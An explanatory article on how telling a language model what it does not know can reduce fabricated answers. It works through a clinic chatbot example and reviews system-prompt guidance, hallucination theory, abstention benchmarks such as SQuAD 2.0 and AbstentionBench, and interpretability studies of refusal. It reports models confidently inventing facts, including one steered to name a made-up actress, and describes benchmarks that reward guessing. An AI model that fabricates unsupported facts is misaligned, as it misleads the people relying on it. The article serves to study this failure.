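# Telling a Language Model What It Does Not Know, as a Way to Prevent Fabrication

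## What does it mean to tell a model what it does not know?

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. They answer many questions correctly, but they write just as fluently when they lack a needed fact, and may then invent a plausible price, date or court case.

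A *fabrication* is a specific, plausible statement that a model presents as fact without support in its training or its context. It is one kind of hallucination, a looser term that also covers errors such as misreading a document. A fabrication can be true by luck. If a model has no information about the price of parking and guesses that it is $4 an hour, it has fabricated the price even if the guess is correct.

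A model's *context* is all the text it receives for a reply, including documents, search results, the conversation so far, and the *system prompt*, which holds the developer's standing instructions and comes before the conversation. Anthropic uses the system prompt of its Claude apps to supply current information, such as today's date, and to encourage certain behaviors, according to its documentation page *System prompts*. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it retains from training, stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The context and the parametric knowledge can disagree, and either can lack a fact that the other has.

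A model *abstains* when it withholds a definite answer, whether by admitting ignorance, asking for details or pointing out a fault in the question. Preventing fabrication is largely a matter of getting the model to abstain when it should. One easy way to try this is to add a *negative-knowledge statement* to the context, which is text describing what information is missing.

Suppose a clinic has a chat assistant on its website, and the developer has put the clinic's records into its context. The records consist of the address, the opening hours, the services, the names of five doctors and the weekly schedules of four of them. They don't include parking prices or a schedule for the fifth doctor, Dr. Varga. A patient asks what parking costs. The model has learned from its training how clinics phrase the answer to that question, but it has no information about this clinic's car park.

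### Four forms of the instruction

The developer can handle the parking question in at least four ways. The table lists them from most general to most specific.

| Form | In the clinic's system prompt | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to abstain | "If you are unsure of an answer, say that you don't know." | Whether it knows the answer |
| Unanswerable cue | "Some questions that patients ask have no answer in these records." | Which questions those are |
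| Scope boundary | "You have the clinic's records as of 1 December. Nothing outside them is available to you." | Whether the records contain the answer |
| Listed gap | "The records contain no parking prices and no schedule for Dr. Varga." | Whether the question concerns one of these items |

Telling a model that it may answer "I don't know" does not tell it what information it lacks, so strictly speaking this is not a negative-knowledge statement. The model must still judge its own certainty, and that judgement is what has failed when a model fabricates.

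An unanswerable cue indicates to the model that some of the questions it is given are unanswerable, or that the current one may be. The cue can be a sentence in the prompt, as in the table, or an extra answer option such as "not in the records".

With a scope boundary, the model only has to search the records for a parking price, rather than judge how sure it is about parking. This is easier, but the model has to read all the records to be confident that the price is missing, because no single passage shows its absence.

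When the prompt lists a gap, the model doesn't even have to search. If a patient asks about parking prices and the prompt contains the words "no parking prices", the model only has to match the question to those words.

Each form in the table is more precise than the one above it but covers fewer questions. The listed gap doesn't help when a patient asks whether the clinic has a bicycle rack. The scope boundary covers that question, and the permission to abstain covers any question a patient might ask. Developers therefore have reason to combine the forms. Experiments are needed to show whether the more specific forms prevent more fabrications.

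### What companies put in their prompts

All four forms appear in one deployed prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions of 1 September for that model in the Claude apps. (Anthropic's documentation exists in several languages, hence the German title; the prompts themselves are in English.)

The permission to abstain comes near the end. If Claude has no real basis for a web address, an identifier, a figure, a name or a fact, it "says it doesn't know rather than guessing". The preceding sentence covers items that Claude has some basis for but cannot verify. Claude may give these but must say they are unverified. The instruction therefore has two thresholds, while the clinic's version has one. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), with the June prompt for the preceding model, has neither sentence. It only has Claude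 admit uncertainty about what it recalls and suggest a web search.

The cue about unanswerable questions concerns attachments. Anthropic warns Claude that a message may imply that a file is attached when none is, because the person may have forgotten to upload it, and tells Claude to check for itself. If asked to summarise a missing file, a model may make up a summary.

There are two scope boundaries. The first comes after a description of Anthropic's products, where Claude is told that its product knowledge "ends here". The second is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model's training text runs out or becomes too sparse to rely on. Anthropic puts this date at the end of June 2026 for Fable 5.1.

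Anthropic then lists message limits, costs and how to perform actions in the app as things Claude doesn't know, and has Claude tell people so and send them to the support site. The referral is useful, and the clinic could copy it: "The records contain no parking prices; patients can ring reception."

Google recommends a similar approach to developers in its guide to prompting Gemini 3 on the Vertex AI cloud platform. Google warns that the model may generate plausible but incorrect information when it lacks facts, such as details about an obscure place, or lacks an ability, such as opening a live web page. It suggests splitting the request into two steps. The model first checks whether it has the information or ability. If it doesn't, it writes "No Info" and stops; otherwise, it answers. The ready-made reply works as an unanswerable cue because its presence in the prompt hints that the request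 may fail.

A cutoff date is of little use unless the model also has today's date, because otherwise it cannot tell how much it has missed. Google's *プロンプト設計戦略*, the Japanese edition of its general guide to prompt design, recommends telling Gemini 3 Flash both that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025 and that the year is 2026. Anthropic likewise has Claude answer as a well-informed person from the month of its cutoff would if they were talking to someone from the current date.

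For one episode, Anthropic told its model more than its cutoff date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a short notice about two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5's cutoff is the end of May, so its training text includes none of this. Anthropic adds in the notice that Claude "knows about them only from this notice" and that things may have developed since. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who drew attention to the passage on 9 August, thought it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. The notice was already in the 24 July version of the prompt and is still in the 9 November version.

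The general rule already covered the suspension. Under its cutoff instructions, Opus 5 neither confirms nor denies claims about later events that it cannot verify, so without the notice Claude would have neither confirmed nor denied a well-publicised act of its own developer. Anthropic supplied the missing information instead of just telling the model it was missing, and stated its source and when it might be out of date. The clinic could do the same by having someone read the sign in the car park.

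Published prompts are an incomplete record of what a model receives. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its own apps, not to products that other companies build on its models. Willison also reports, based partly on what Claude told him, that the apps add blocks of instructions Anthropic has not published. And a line in a deployed prompt shows only that a developer thought it worth including.

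### Why no list of gaps is complete

Suppose the clinic's developer tries to list everything the records lack. The list might start with parking prices and Dr. Varga's schedule, then go on to the bicycle rack, the wireless password, the languages the receptionist speaks, and whether the lift takes a wheelchair of a certain width. The developer could never finish it, because the records contain a finite number of facts and patients could ask an unlimited number of questions about the clinic. The list can also include only the gaps that somebody has thought of, and the model is most likely to fabricate answers about the others.

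Database designers have long had to decide what silence means. An airline's database has a row for every flight that exists and none for the flights that don't. If a traveller asks for a direct flight from Oslo to Lima on Tuesday and the database has no such row, the system answers that there is no such flight. It relies on the *closed-world assumption*: any simple fact that does not follow from the database counts as false. With *D* for the database and *p* for a simple fact, the rule is

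if *D* does not entail *p*, conclude not-*p*.

Under the *open-world assumption*, a statement is true if it follows from the database, false if its negation follows, and unknown if neither does.

People switch between the two without noticing. In an example Google uses to show how to control the format of a reply, a customer orders a burger and a drink, and the model fills in a form: one hamburger, one drink, zero cheeseburgers, zero fries. The customer never said "no fries", but everybody understands that an order is complete, so not mentioning fries means ordering none.

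An assistant answering from the clinic's records needs both assumptions. Say the records list five doctors, and a patient asks for a Dr. Brandt, who is not among them. If the list is complete, the assistant should answer that no Dr. Brandt works there, and "I don't know" would be too cautious. Dr. Osei's schedule shows Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so if the schedule is complete, she is not in on Thursday. The records have no schedule for Dr. Varga, so the assistant cannot tell whether Dr. Varga is in on Thursday. The parking price is also missing. If the assistant treats it the way the airline treats a missing flight, it will conclude that parking is free, which is a fabrication, even though the same rule works for the list of doctors.

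The developer can close the world one topic at a time by stating that a particular record is complete, as in "This is the full list of our doctors." The model can then rule out any name that is not on the list, whereas a list of absent doctors could never cover every name. The other topics stay open. For these, the developer can write one scope boundary that covers them all and list gaps for the few that patients ask about most.

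Telling a model that a list is complete can mislead it when the list goes out of date, which seems to have happened to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) preserves two successive versions of one prompt. In the version of 24 November 2025, a list of products ends with the sentence "There are no other Anthropic products." By 18 January 2026, the list also included Cowork, a desktop tool for automating files and tasks. Anthropic had replaced the old sentence with a statement that Claude "does not know other details about Anthropic's products", since these may have changed after the last edit. The old sentence gave Claude grounds to tell a user that Cowork did not exist. Prompts generally go out of date, but with the new wording Claude should at worst say that it does not know about a product, and the statement remains true when the next one appears.

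Google's template for strict grounding, which means confining a model to the text the developer supplies, mixes the closed-world and open-world assumptions in one paragraph. It makes the supplied context the absolute limit of truth, so that any fact not mentioned there counts as "completely untruthful", which is the closed-world assumption. Yet it ends by telling the model to state that the information is not available if the context does not contain the exact answer, which is the open-world reply. If someone asks "Does the clinic have a bicycle rack?" and the records don't mention one, the first instruction implies that the answer is no, while the second has the model say that the records don't cover bicycle racks. A clinic would plainly want the second answer, so a developer who borrows the template would do well to drop the word "untruthful".

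The same Google guide also advises against blanket instructions such as "do not infer", because the model may apply them so broadly that it fails at basic arithmetic or at combining facts from different parts of a document. It suggests allowing calculation and deduction from the supplied text while excluding outside information. Yet its strict grounding template forbids the model to "assume or infer from the provided facts". A clinic assistant that took this literally could not say that Dr. Osei is away on Thursdays, because the records imply this but don't state it. A scope boundary should therefore make clear that the model may use only the records and what follows from them.

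### Missing facts and forbidden ones

The parking price is missing from both the clinic's records and the model's parametric knowledge, because the clinic never published it. This is a case of true absence. The statement "the records contain no parking prices" is accurate, and a model that disregards it can only invent a price.

Now suppose a patient asks whether paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. The records don't cover this either, but the model learned in training that they are. If the system prompt has told the model that nothing outside the records is available to it, the model has to pretend ignorance. That sentence in the prompt is worded as a description, but it is false and works only as an order. A model that disregards the order may well give a correct and useful answer.

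The two cases are easy to confuse because the same wording can serve for both, and because a single boundary usually covers some facts the model has and some it lacks. However, they require different evidence. If a model withholds a fact it has, it has obeyed the instruction, but this does not show that the same instruction would stop it from inventing a fact it lacks. Likewise, a model that gives a forbidden but correct answer has broken a rule without fabricating anything.

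Some deployed instructions fall in between. Anthropic instructs Claude to say that it doesn't know what Claude costs. The company publishes its prices, so the training data of a model with a mid-2026 cutoff very probably included some of them, but the model can't be sure they still hold. Saying "I don't know" is therefore true of the current price but a pretence about last spring's.

A model can also be told to withhold an answer without pretending not to know it. For over-the-counter children's medicines, Anthropic tells Opus 5 to take the dose from the product's label, found by web search where search is available. Without a label, Claude "doesn't give a number from memory" and points the parent to the dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The instruction rules out memory as a source for a figure where, according to the prompt, a small error can harm an infant. Claude may well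 remember a number, and it doesn't have to deny that. Anthropic added the passage between the July and October versions of the prompt.

Pretended ignorance is also harder to sustain than real ignorance, because the model can fall back on what it knows. Google warns that if a prompt contradicts the real world, for example by saying that crabs don't exist, the model may disregard it and answer from its training. Google suggests stating that the supplied context is the only source of truth for the session, which is the purpose of the strict grounding template. A model doesn't need such a forceful instruction to avoid revealing something it never learned, such as the price of an unfamiliar car park.

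### Counting the outcomes

To find out whether any of this wording helps, a tester needs some questions that the records answer and some that they don't. Suppose the clinic's developer writes 100 questions, of which the records answer 70. The clinic and all the numbers are invented. When the assistant is given only permission to abstain, it produces the following results.

| | Records contain the answer (70) | Records lack the answer (30) |
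|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 58 | none possible |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 9 |
| Abstention | 8 | 21 |

That makes 58 correct answers, 13 wrong answers, 21 correct abstentions and 8 cases of *over-abstention*, which means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly. The nine wrong answers in the right-hand column are fabrications. A lucky guess at the parking price would also be a fabrication, because nothing supported it. The four wrong answers in the left-hand column are a mixture, and some may be misreadings of a schedule.

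*Abstention recall* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains:

abstention recall = 21 / (21 + 9) = 21 / 30 = 70%.

Some papers call abstention recall "abstention accuracy", but that name is too broad because the figure excludes the 70 answerable questions. An assistant that replied "I don't know" to everything would be useless, yet its abstention recall would be 100%. The figure is therefore best reported alongside the share of answerable questions lost to over-abstention, here 8 out of 70, or about 11%.

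Suppose the developer now adds the scope boundary and the two listed gaps and asks the same 100 questions again. The assistant abstains on 27 of the 30 unanswerable questions, so abstention recall rises to 90% and fabrications fall from nine to three. But it also abstains more often on the answerable questions. Of those 70, it gets 52 right and 3 wrong, and abstains on 15. If the developer adds correct answers to correct abstentions, both prompts score 79 (58 + 21 for the first and 52 + 27 for the second).

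The second prompt reduces wrong answers from 13 to 6 but raises needless abstentions from 8 to 15. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a needless abstention, the total harm is 13*c* + 8 with the first prompt and 6*c* + 15 with the second, so the second is better whenever *c* is greater than 1. That is clearly the case for a clinic, because a patient who turns up on the wrong day for Dr. Varga has lost more than one who had to ring reception.

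An abstention on an answerable question counts as over-abstention only if the model would otherwise have answered correctly. The direct way to check is to ask the same question without the added statement. For pretended ignorance, the tester also has to settle what the clinic wants before counting. When the assistant declines to say whether paracetamol is acetaminophen, it has abstained correctly if the clinic wants answers only from its records, but it has over-abstained if the clinic only wanted to prevent invented prices.

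## Why do models invent answers, and what could such a statement change?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In post-training, developers turn this *base model* into an assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrication to both stages. It argues that pretraining produces errors on rarely seen facts, and that the tests developers use to compare finished models reward guessing.

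"Why Language Models Hallucinate" first gives the example of asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday. The prompt requested the date only "if you know", but the model guessed 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

### Errors from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues prove that writing valid text is, in a precise sense, harder than telling valid text from errors. They imagine a sorting test made up half of real text and half of plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are *E* possible errors, count a text as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. Then

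writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid responses and *δ* measures miscalibration, explained below. For a birthday, *V*/*E* is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates and only one right one, plus "I don't know".

The proof considers the two ways of failing the sorting test. If an error is above the cut-off, the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/*E*, at least twice its weight in the test. If valid texts are below the cut-off, the model gives them too little probability. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as real text has there, and *δ* is the difference between the two. Valid texts can account for at most *V*/*E* of the model's probability below the cut-off, so the rest must be on errors.

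Pretraining keeps *δ* small. If a model put too much probability above the cut-off, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, and training finds improvements of this kind.

Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can sort correct spellings from misspellings it has never seen. Birthdays follow none. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Facts seen once are a guide to how many the model has missed altogether. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large collection appear only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays in a fresh batch of text will be new. The bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

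error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of one-off facts and *N* the number of training examples. With *s* at 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A well-calibrated base model would therefore get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong.

This holds even if every training document is true and many of them contain "I don't know". But it assumes that the facts are independent of each other and that each can be written in only one way. It also doesn't explain why models often invent references to books and articles, since most publications are mentioned more than once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

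The clinic's parking price is an extreme case, since it appears in no training document at all.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle remove these errors, because nothing requires an assistant to keep the base model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests make this harder. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

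A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same team tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. The model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. This reduced wrong answers in all four models. But it also reduced the share of questions answered correctly, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

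Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring and stating it in the question. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores minus *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to

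*p* > *t*.

So the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At *t* = 0, a wrong answer loses no points, so any guess is worth making. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which is a misprint.) With a 60% chance of being right, the model's expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

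Which of the clinic's two prompts scores higher depends on *t*. The first prompt gave 58 correct and 13 wrong answers, and the second gave 52 correct and 6 wrong. The first scores higher at *t* = 0, with 58 against 52, but the second scores higher at *t* = 0.75, with 34 against 19.

### Changing the estimate or changing the payoff

A prompt can affect either of the rule's two quantities. Listing a gap affects *p*. For example, "The records contain no parking prices" is evidence that any price the model gives would be a guess. Permission to abstain affects the payoff by making "I don't know" an acceptable reply. A stated penalty also affects the payoff, by lowering it for wrong answers.

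The table applies the rule to the parking question, with invented numbers. The estimate is the model's own, and may be mistaken.

| What the prompt adds | Estimated chance that "$4 an hour" is right | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 0 | Fabricates |
| Listed gap | 2% | 0 | Fabricates |
| Permission to abstain | 30% | 50% | Abstains |
| Permission, but the model is overconfident | 80% | 50% | Fabricates |
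| Listed gap and permission | 2% | 50% | Abstains |

In the second row, the listed gap leads the model to rate its guess as very unlikely to be right. But it will still guess if training has taught it that even a bad guess is better than a blank. In the fourth row, the model would leave a blank if it were unsure, but it overestimates the chance that its guess is right. It may have seen so many car parks at $4 an hour that it takes a common price for this clinic's price. Permission to leave a blank doesn't correct that error, but listing the gap does.

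When a model has already learned a fact in training, a scope boundary can change its behaviour only by telling it that the developer doesn't want the answer. For example, a model that has learned that paracetamol is acetaminophen will rate that answer as almost certainly right, whatever the clinic's records contain.

In practice, a listed gap probably affects the payoff too, because a developer who writes "no parking prices" also hints that "we don't have that information" would be a welcome reply. A deployed model receives no points, so a stated penalty can influence it only if training has made it respond to such statements. Some developers train for this directly, using a reward based on the threshold rule, as in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026).

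### Whether models respond to a stated payoff

The four models in the *Nature* article abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues found that all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if the models had abstained on every question.

Small open models respond even less to the size of the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions. With the threshold set at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, though a higher threshold should raise it. Models abstained 55% of the time when told they could abstain, with no mention of a threshold,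 and 24% of the time when given a rule stated in penalty points. Moon also cites work in which just adding an "Unknown" option increased abstention on true/false questions.

Misjudged knowledge is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the threshold rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. So these models often abstain when a prompt names abstention as a reply, but they barely consider the value of abstaining. At 91% abstention, they withheld many answers they would have got right, since they got between 35% and 61% right when forced to answer.

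Wording matters in larger models as well. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to pass a question to another model when their confidence fell below a stated level. The prompt for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, so they generated 20 paraphrases. With the threshold at 100%, 13 of these made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time. Rewording doesn't always help, though. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, even when an added sentence told them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty.

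This suggests that a clinic should tell the model what to reply ("say that the records don't cover it") rather than describe how bad a wrong answer would be.

### What happens inside the model

Researchers can partly trace how a model decides to decline a question. A model represents concepts as patterns in its internal activity, called features. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature and observe how the answer changes.

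Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer for Michael Batkin because it did not recognize the name. The researchers found that refusal is the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active for any question unless features that respond to familiar people and things suppress it. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude replied that Michael Batkin plays chess.

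An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), found internal signals for whether a model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. It identified the signals using a base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version. This also suggests that post-training repurposed an existing recognition mechanism.

Models also withhold answers for reasons other than missing knowledge. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons: ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. For each, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one element. For ambiguity, one prompt mentions "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*" and the other omits the year, so the title could mean more than one film. For missing knowledge, they paired "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" with the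 same question about *Starlight Reverie*, which doesn't exist. For harm, they paired a request for a tutorial on picking a lock with one for a tutorial on drafting a meal plan.

They calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity across 64 pairs of each type, which they call an abstention direction. Adding this direction to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made it abstain more on ambiguous questions and on questions about fictional things. The model already refused every harmful request. Subtracting the direction reduced abstention for all three types of prompt.

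The three directions overlap a little. Itai and colleagues report cosine similarities (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) of 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Random directions stay within about 0.02 of zero. The overlap affects the model's answers. When the researchers subtracted the harm direction, the model stopped saying that it didn't recognise a fictional character and named an invented actress who had supposedly played her. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds a larger component shared by refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for safety.

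None of these experiments included a statement of what the model doesn't know in the context, so it is a guess that such a statement works by keeping the "can't answer" features active. The guess is reasonable, since Itai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a safety instruction in the prompt moved the model's internal state in a direction that made refusal more likely. But their own results come from two small models, and their only examples of missing knowledge are things that don't exist, whereas the clinic exists and only its parking price is missing.

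### Is a familiar subject the riskiest?

Anthropic's finding implies that fabrication should be most likely when the model recognises a subject but lacks the fact it is asked for. If the model doesn't recognise the subject, nothing suppresses its default, and it abstains. Recognising the subject suppresses that default, which leads to a correct answer if the model has the fact. If it lacks the fact, the default is still suppressed, and the model has to produce something. In terms of the threshold rule, the model is using familiarity as a stand-in for *p*, and in this case familiarity is misleading.

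Anthropic describes misfires of this kind, in which Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. In one case its researchers traced, they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name a paper.

Larger studies support parts of the prediction. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of difficult questions, models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of mainly Polish models, an internal signal of unfamiliarity detected people the model didn't know, but not facts it didn't know. Google's Gemma-4-12B, tested for comparison, consistently declined to answer questions about 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure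 ones, but only 7 of the 42 it knew. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), training models to refuse was difficult when their errors came from what they had learned about the subject. After training on 1,000 such errors, one model refused in only 33% of new cases.

Other results count against the simplest version, in which fame itself causes fabrication. In a test in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two scientists and made fewer mistakes when the wrong one was more famous. One Claude configuration was wrong 17% of the time in those cases and 34% in the rest. The errors seemed to come from specific associations, such as linking a person with an institution or an award. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), about 76% of GPT-5.4's statements were correct for obscure subjects and 79% for popular ones.

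That last comparison is inconclusive because a model also has more facts about popular subjects, which raises its score. A direct test would use only facts that the model lacks, vary how familiar the subject is, and count fabrications. None of these studies did that, so the prediction is plausible but untested. If it is right, listing gaps is most useful for subjects that the model recognises. For example, an assistant for a world-famous hospital would need the statement "no parking prices" more than the clinic's assistant does.

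### Is fabrication unavoidable?

Several researchers have offered proofs that language models must hallucinate. If the proofs are correct, it matters whether they apply to a model that has been told what it does not know.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model as an auction in which internal components, each with partial knowledge, compete to shape the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties: it reports the components' knowledge truthfully, adds no confidence beyond what they supply, draws on every relevant component, and is the best answer their knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the components achieves all four when they compete over a fact they all hold. A second theorem, about probabilities, applies when components disagree about the word that actually comes next. A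 third shows that in the standard network design, under Karpowicz's way of accounting for each component's contribution, the combined answer always carries more confidence than the components supplied.

A negative-knowledge statement might remove the competition or the disagreement if every component used it, but it can't remove the excess in the third theorem, which is present for any prompt. "Hallucination" in these theorems means excess confidence, and Karpowicz states that an overconfident answer can still be true, so the theorems don't show that a model must invent a price.

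In Karpowicz's example, a user asks how talks between two countries ended, and the model knows only that they were negotiating a trade agreement. It can reply that they were negotiating but that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz counts this reply as truthful and as using what the model knows, though the user may find it unsatisfying. The reply contains no fabrication, and it is the one that a statement such as "the outcome is not recorded" should encourage.

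Other proofs depend on how they define hallucination. Karpowicz summarises one by Xu and colleagues, who count any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output as a hallucination, then show that no model can learn every computable function. By that definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists. The proof rules out a model that is always right, but it leaves open the possibility of a model that abstains when it would be wrong.

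Kalai and colleagues limit their bound to base models. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, lists the idea that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception, since models can abstain when uncertain.

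The bound may not apply to a listed gap, even for a base model. It concerns arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a pattern. The right response to a parking question that follows the words "The records contain no parking prices" isn't arbitrary, because text that begins like that nearly always goes on to say that the price isn't available. A model can learn this pattern as it learns spelling. This exception covers only the gaps that someone has written down.

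## Can models notice an unanswerable question without being told?

Telling a model what it doesn't know is useful only if the model would otherwise fail to notice the gap, or would notice it and answer anyway. Researchers test for this by asking models questions that have no answer and counting how often they abstain.

### SQuAD 2.0

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the original version, every paragraph contained the answer to its questions, so a program could do well by picking the phrase that best matched the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer.

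Crowdworkers wrote up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty. The paragraph doesn't give it, but a careless reader might copy the name of the act.

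Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the questions. In most, the worker had altered a fact from the paragraph, for example by swapping a name or date (21 questions) or using an antonym (20). Only 24 simply asked for something the paragraph doesn't cover, as the clinic's patient does when asking about parking. Another 7 turned out to be answerable.

A system scores 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and 0 for any other reply. On an answerable question, its score depends on how closely its words overlap with the reference answer. The best of the three systems tested averaged 66.3 out of 100, down from 85.8 for the same design on the original SQuAD. People averaged 89.5. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because 48.9% of the test questions had no answer. When people or systems answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the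 plausible wrong answer that the crowdworker had identified.

Systems improved quickly. In *ALBERT* (2019), a language model of the same name scored 92.2 on SQuAD 2.0, higher than people. But such systems had trained on SQuAD 2.0's own training questions, and the skill didn't carry over well to other text. In *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) trained a similar model that scored 81 on SQuAD 2.0, then gave it simple questions about single sentences from another source. One question asked when the arrest happened in "He was arrested for his crimes". The model scored only 28 on unanswerable questions like this one, even though the sentences contained no date or place that it could mistake for the answer.

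The training could also make models abstain too readily. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) added a misleading sentence to paragraphs that contained the answer. One model trained on SQuAD 2.0 then changed its correct answer to "no answer" on about 20% of the questions.

SQuAD 2.0 doesn't show whether systems or people notice an unanswerable question without being told. The systems were trained on more than 43,000 such questions, and the researchers told the human participants to expect some in every paragraph.

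### Five reasons a question has no answer

Users ask chat assistants a wider range of unanswerable questions than SQuAD 2.0 contains. The table lists five reasons a question may have no answer, using the clinic as an example.

| Reason | A patient asks | Could the developer have listed the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | "How bad will the flu be next winter?" | Yes, but a model can usually learn from its training that nobody knows |
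| The context lacks the answer | "What does parking cost?" | Yes, if the developer thinks of it |
| The question has a false premise | "When is Dr. Brandt in?" | No, but the developer can state that the list of doctors is complete |
| The question is underspecified | "How much should I give my son?" | No, but the developer can state that a dose depends on the medicine and the child's weight |
| The answer may be out of date | "Is Dr. Osei in this Friday?" | No, but the developer can give the date of the records |

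Listing gaps is most useful when the context lacks the answer, because the developer knows what is in the records and can guess what patients will ask. When a question is underspecified, only the patient knows the missing detail. The developer can't predict who will leave it out, so the model has to notice that it needs to ask.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on all five kinds of question, and also on subjective questions, such as who is the most innovative living inventor. A model that answers with a name has been too definite, but it hasn't necessarily fabricated anything.

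The benchmark combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and has over 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. The researchers made three of the datasets by taking maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. In one, the model is asked how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground, without being told the ladder's length. To test for out-of-date answers, the researchers compared the October and December 2024 versions of a set of questions on current affairs, and counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed.

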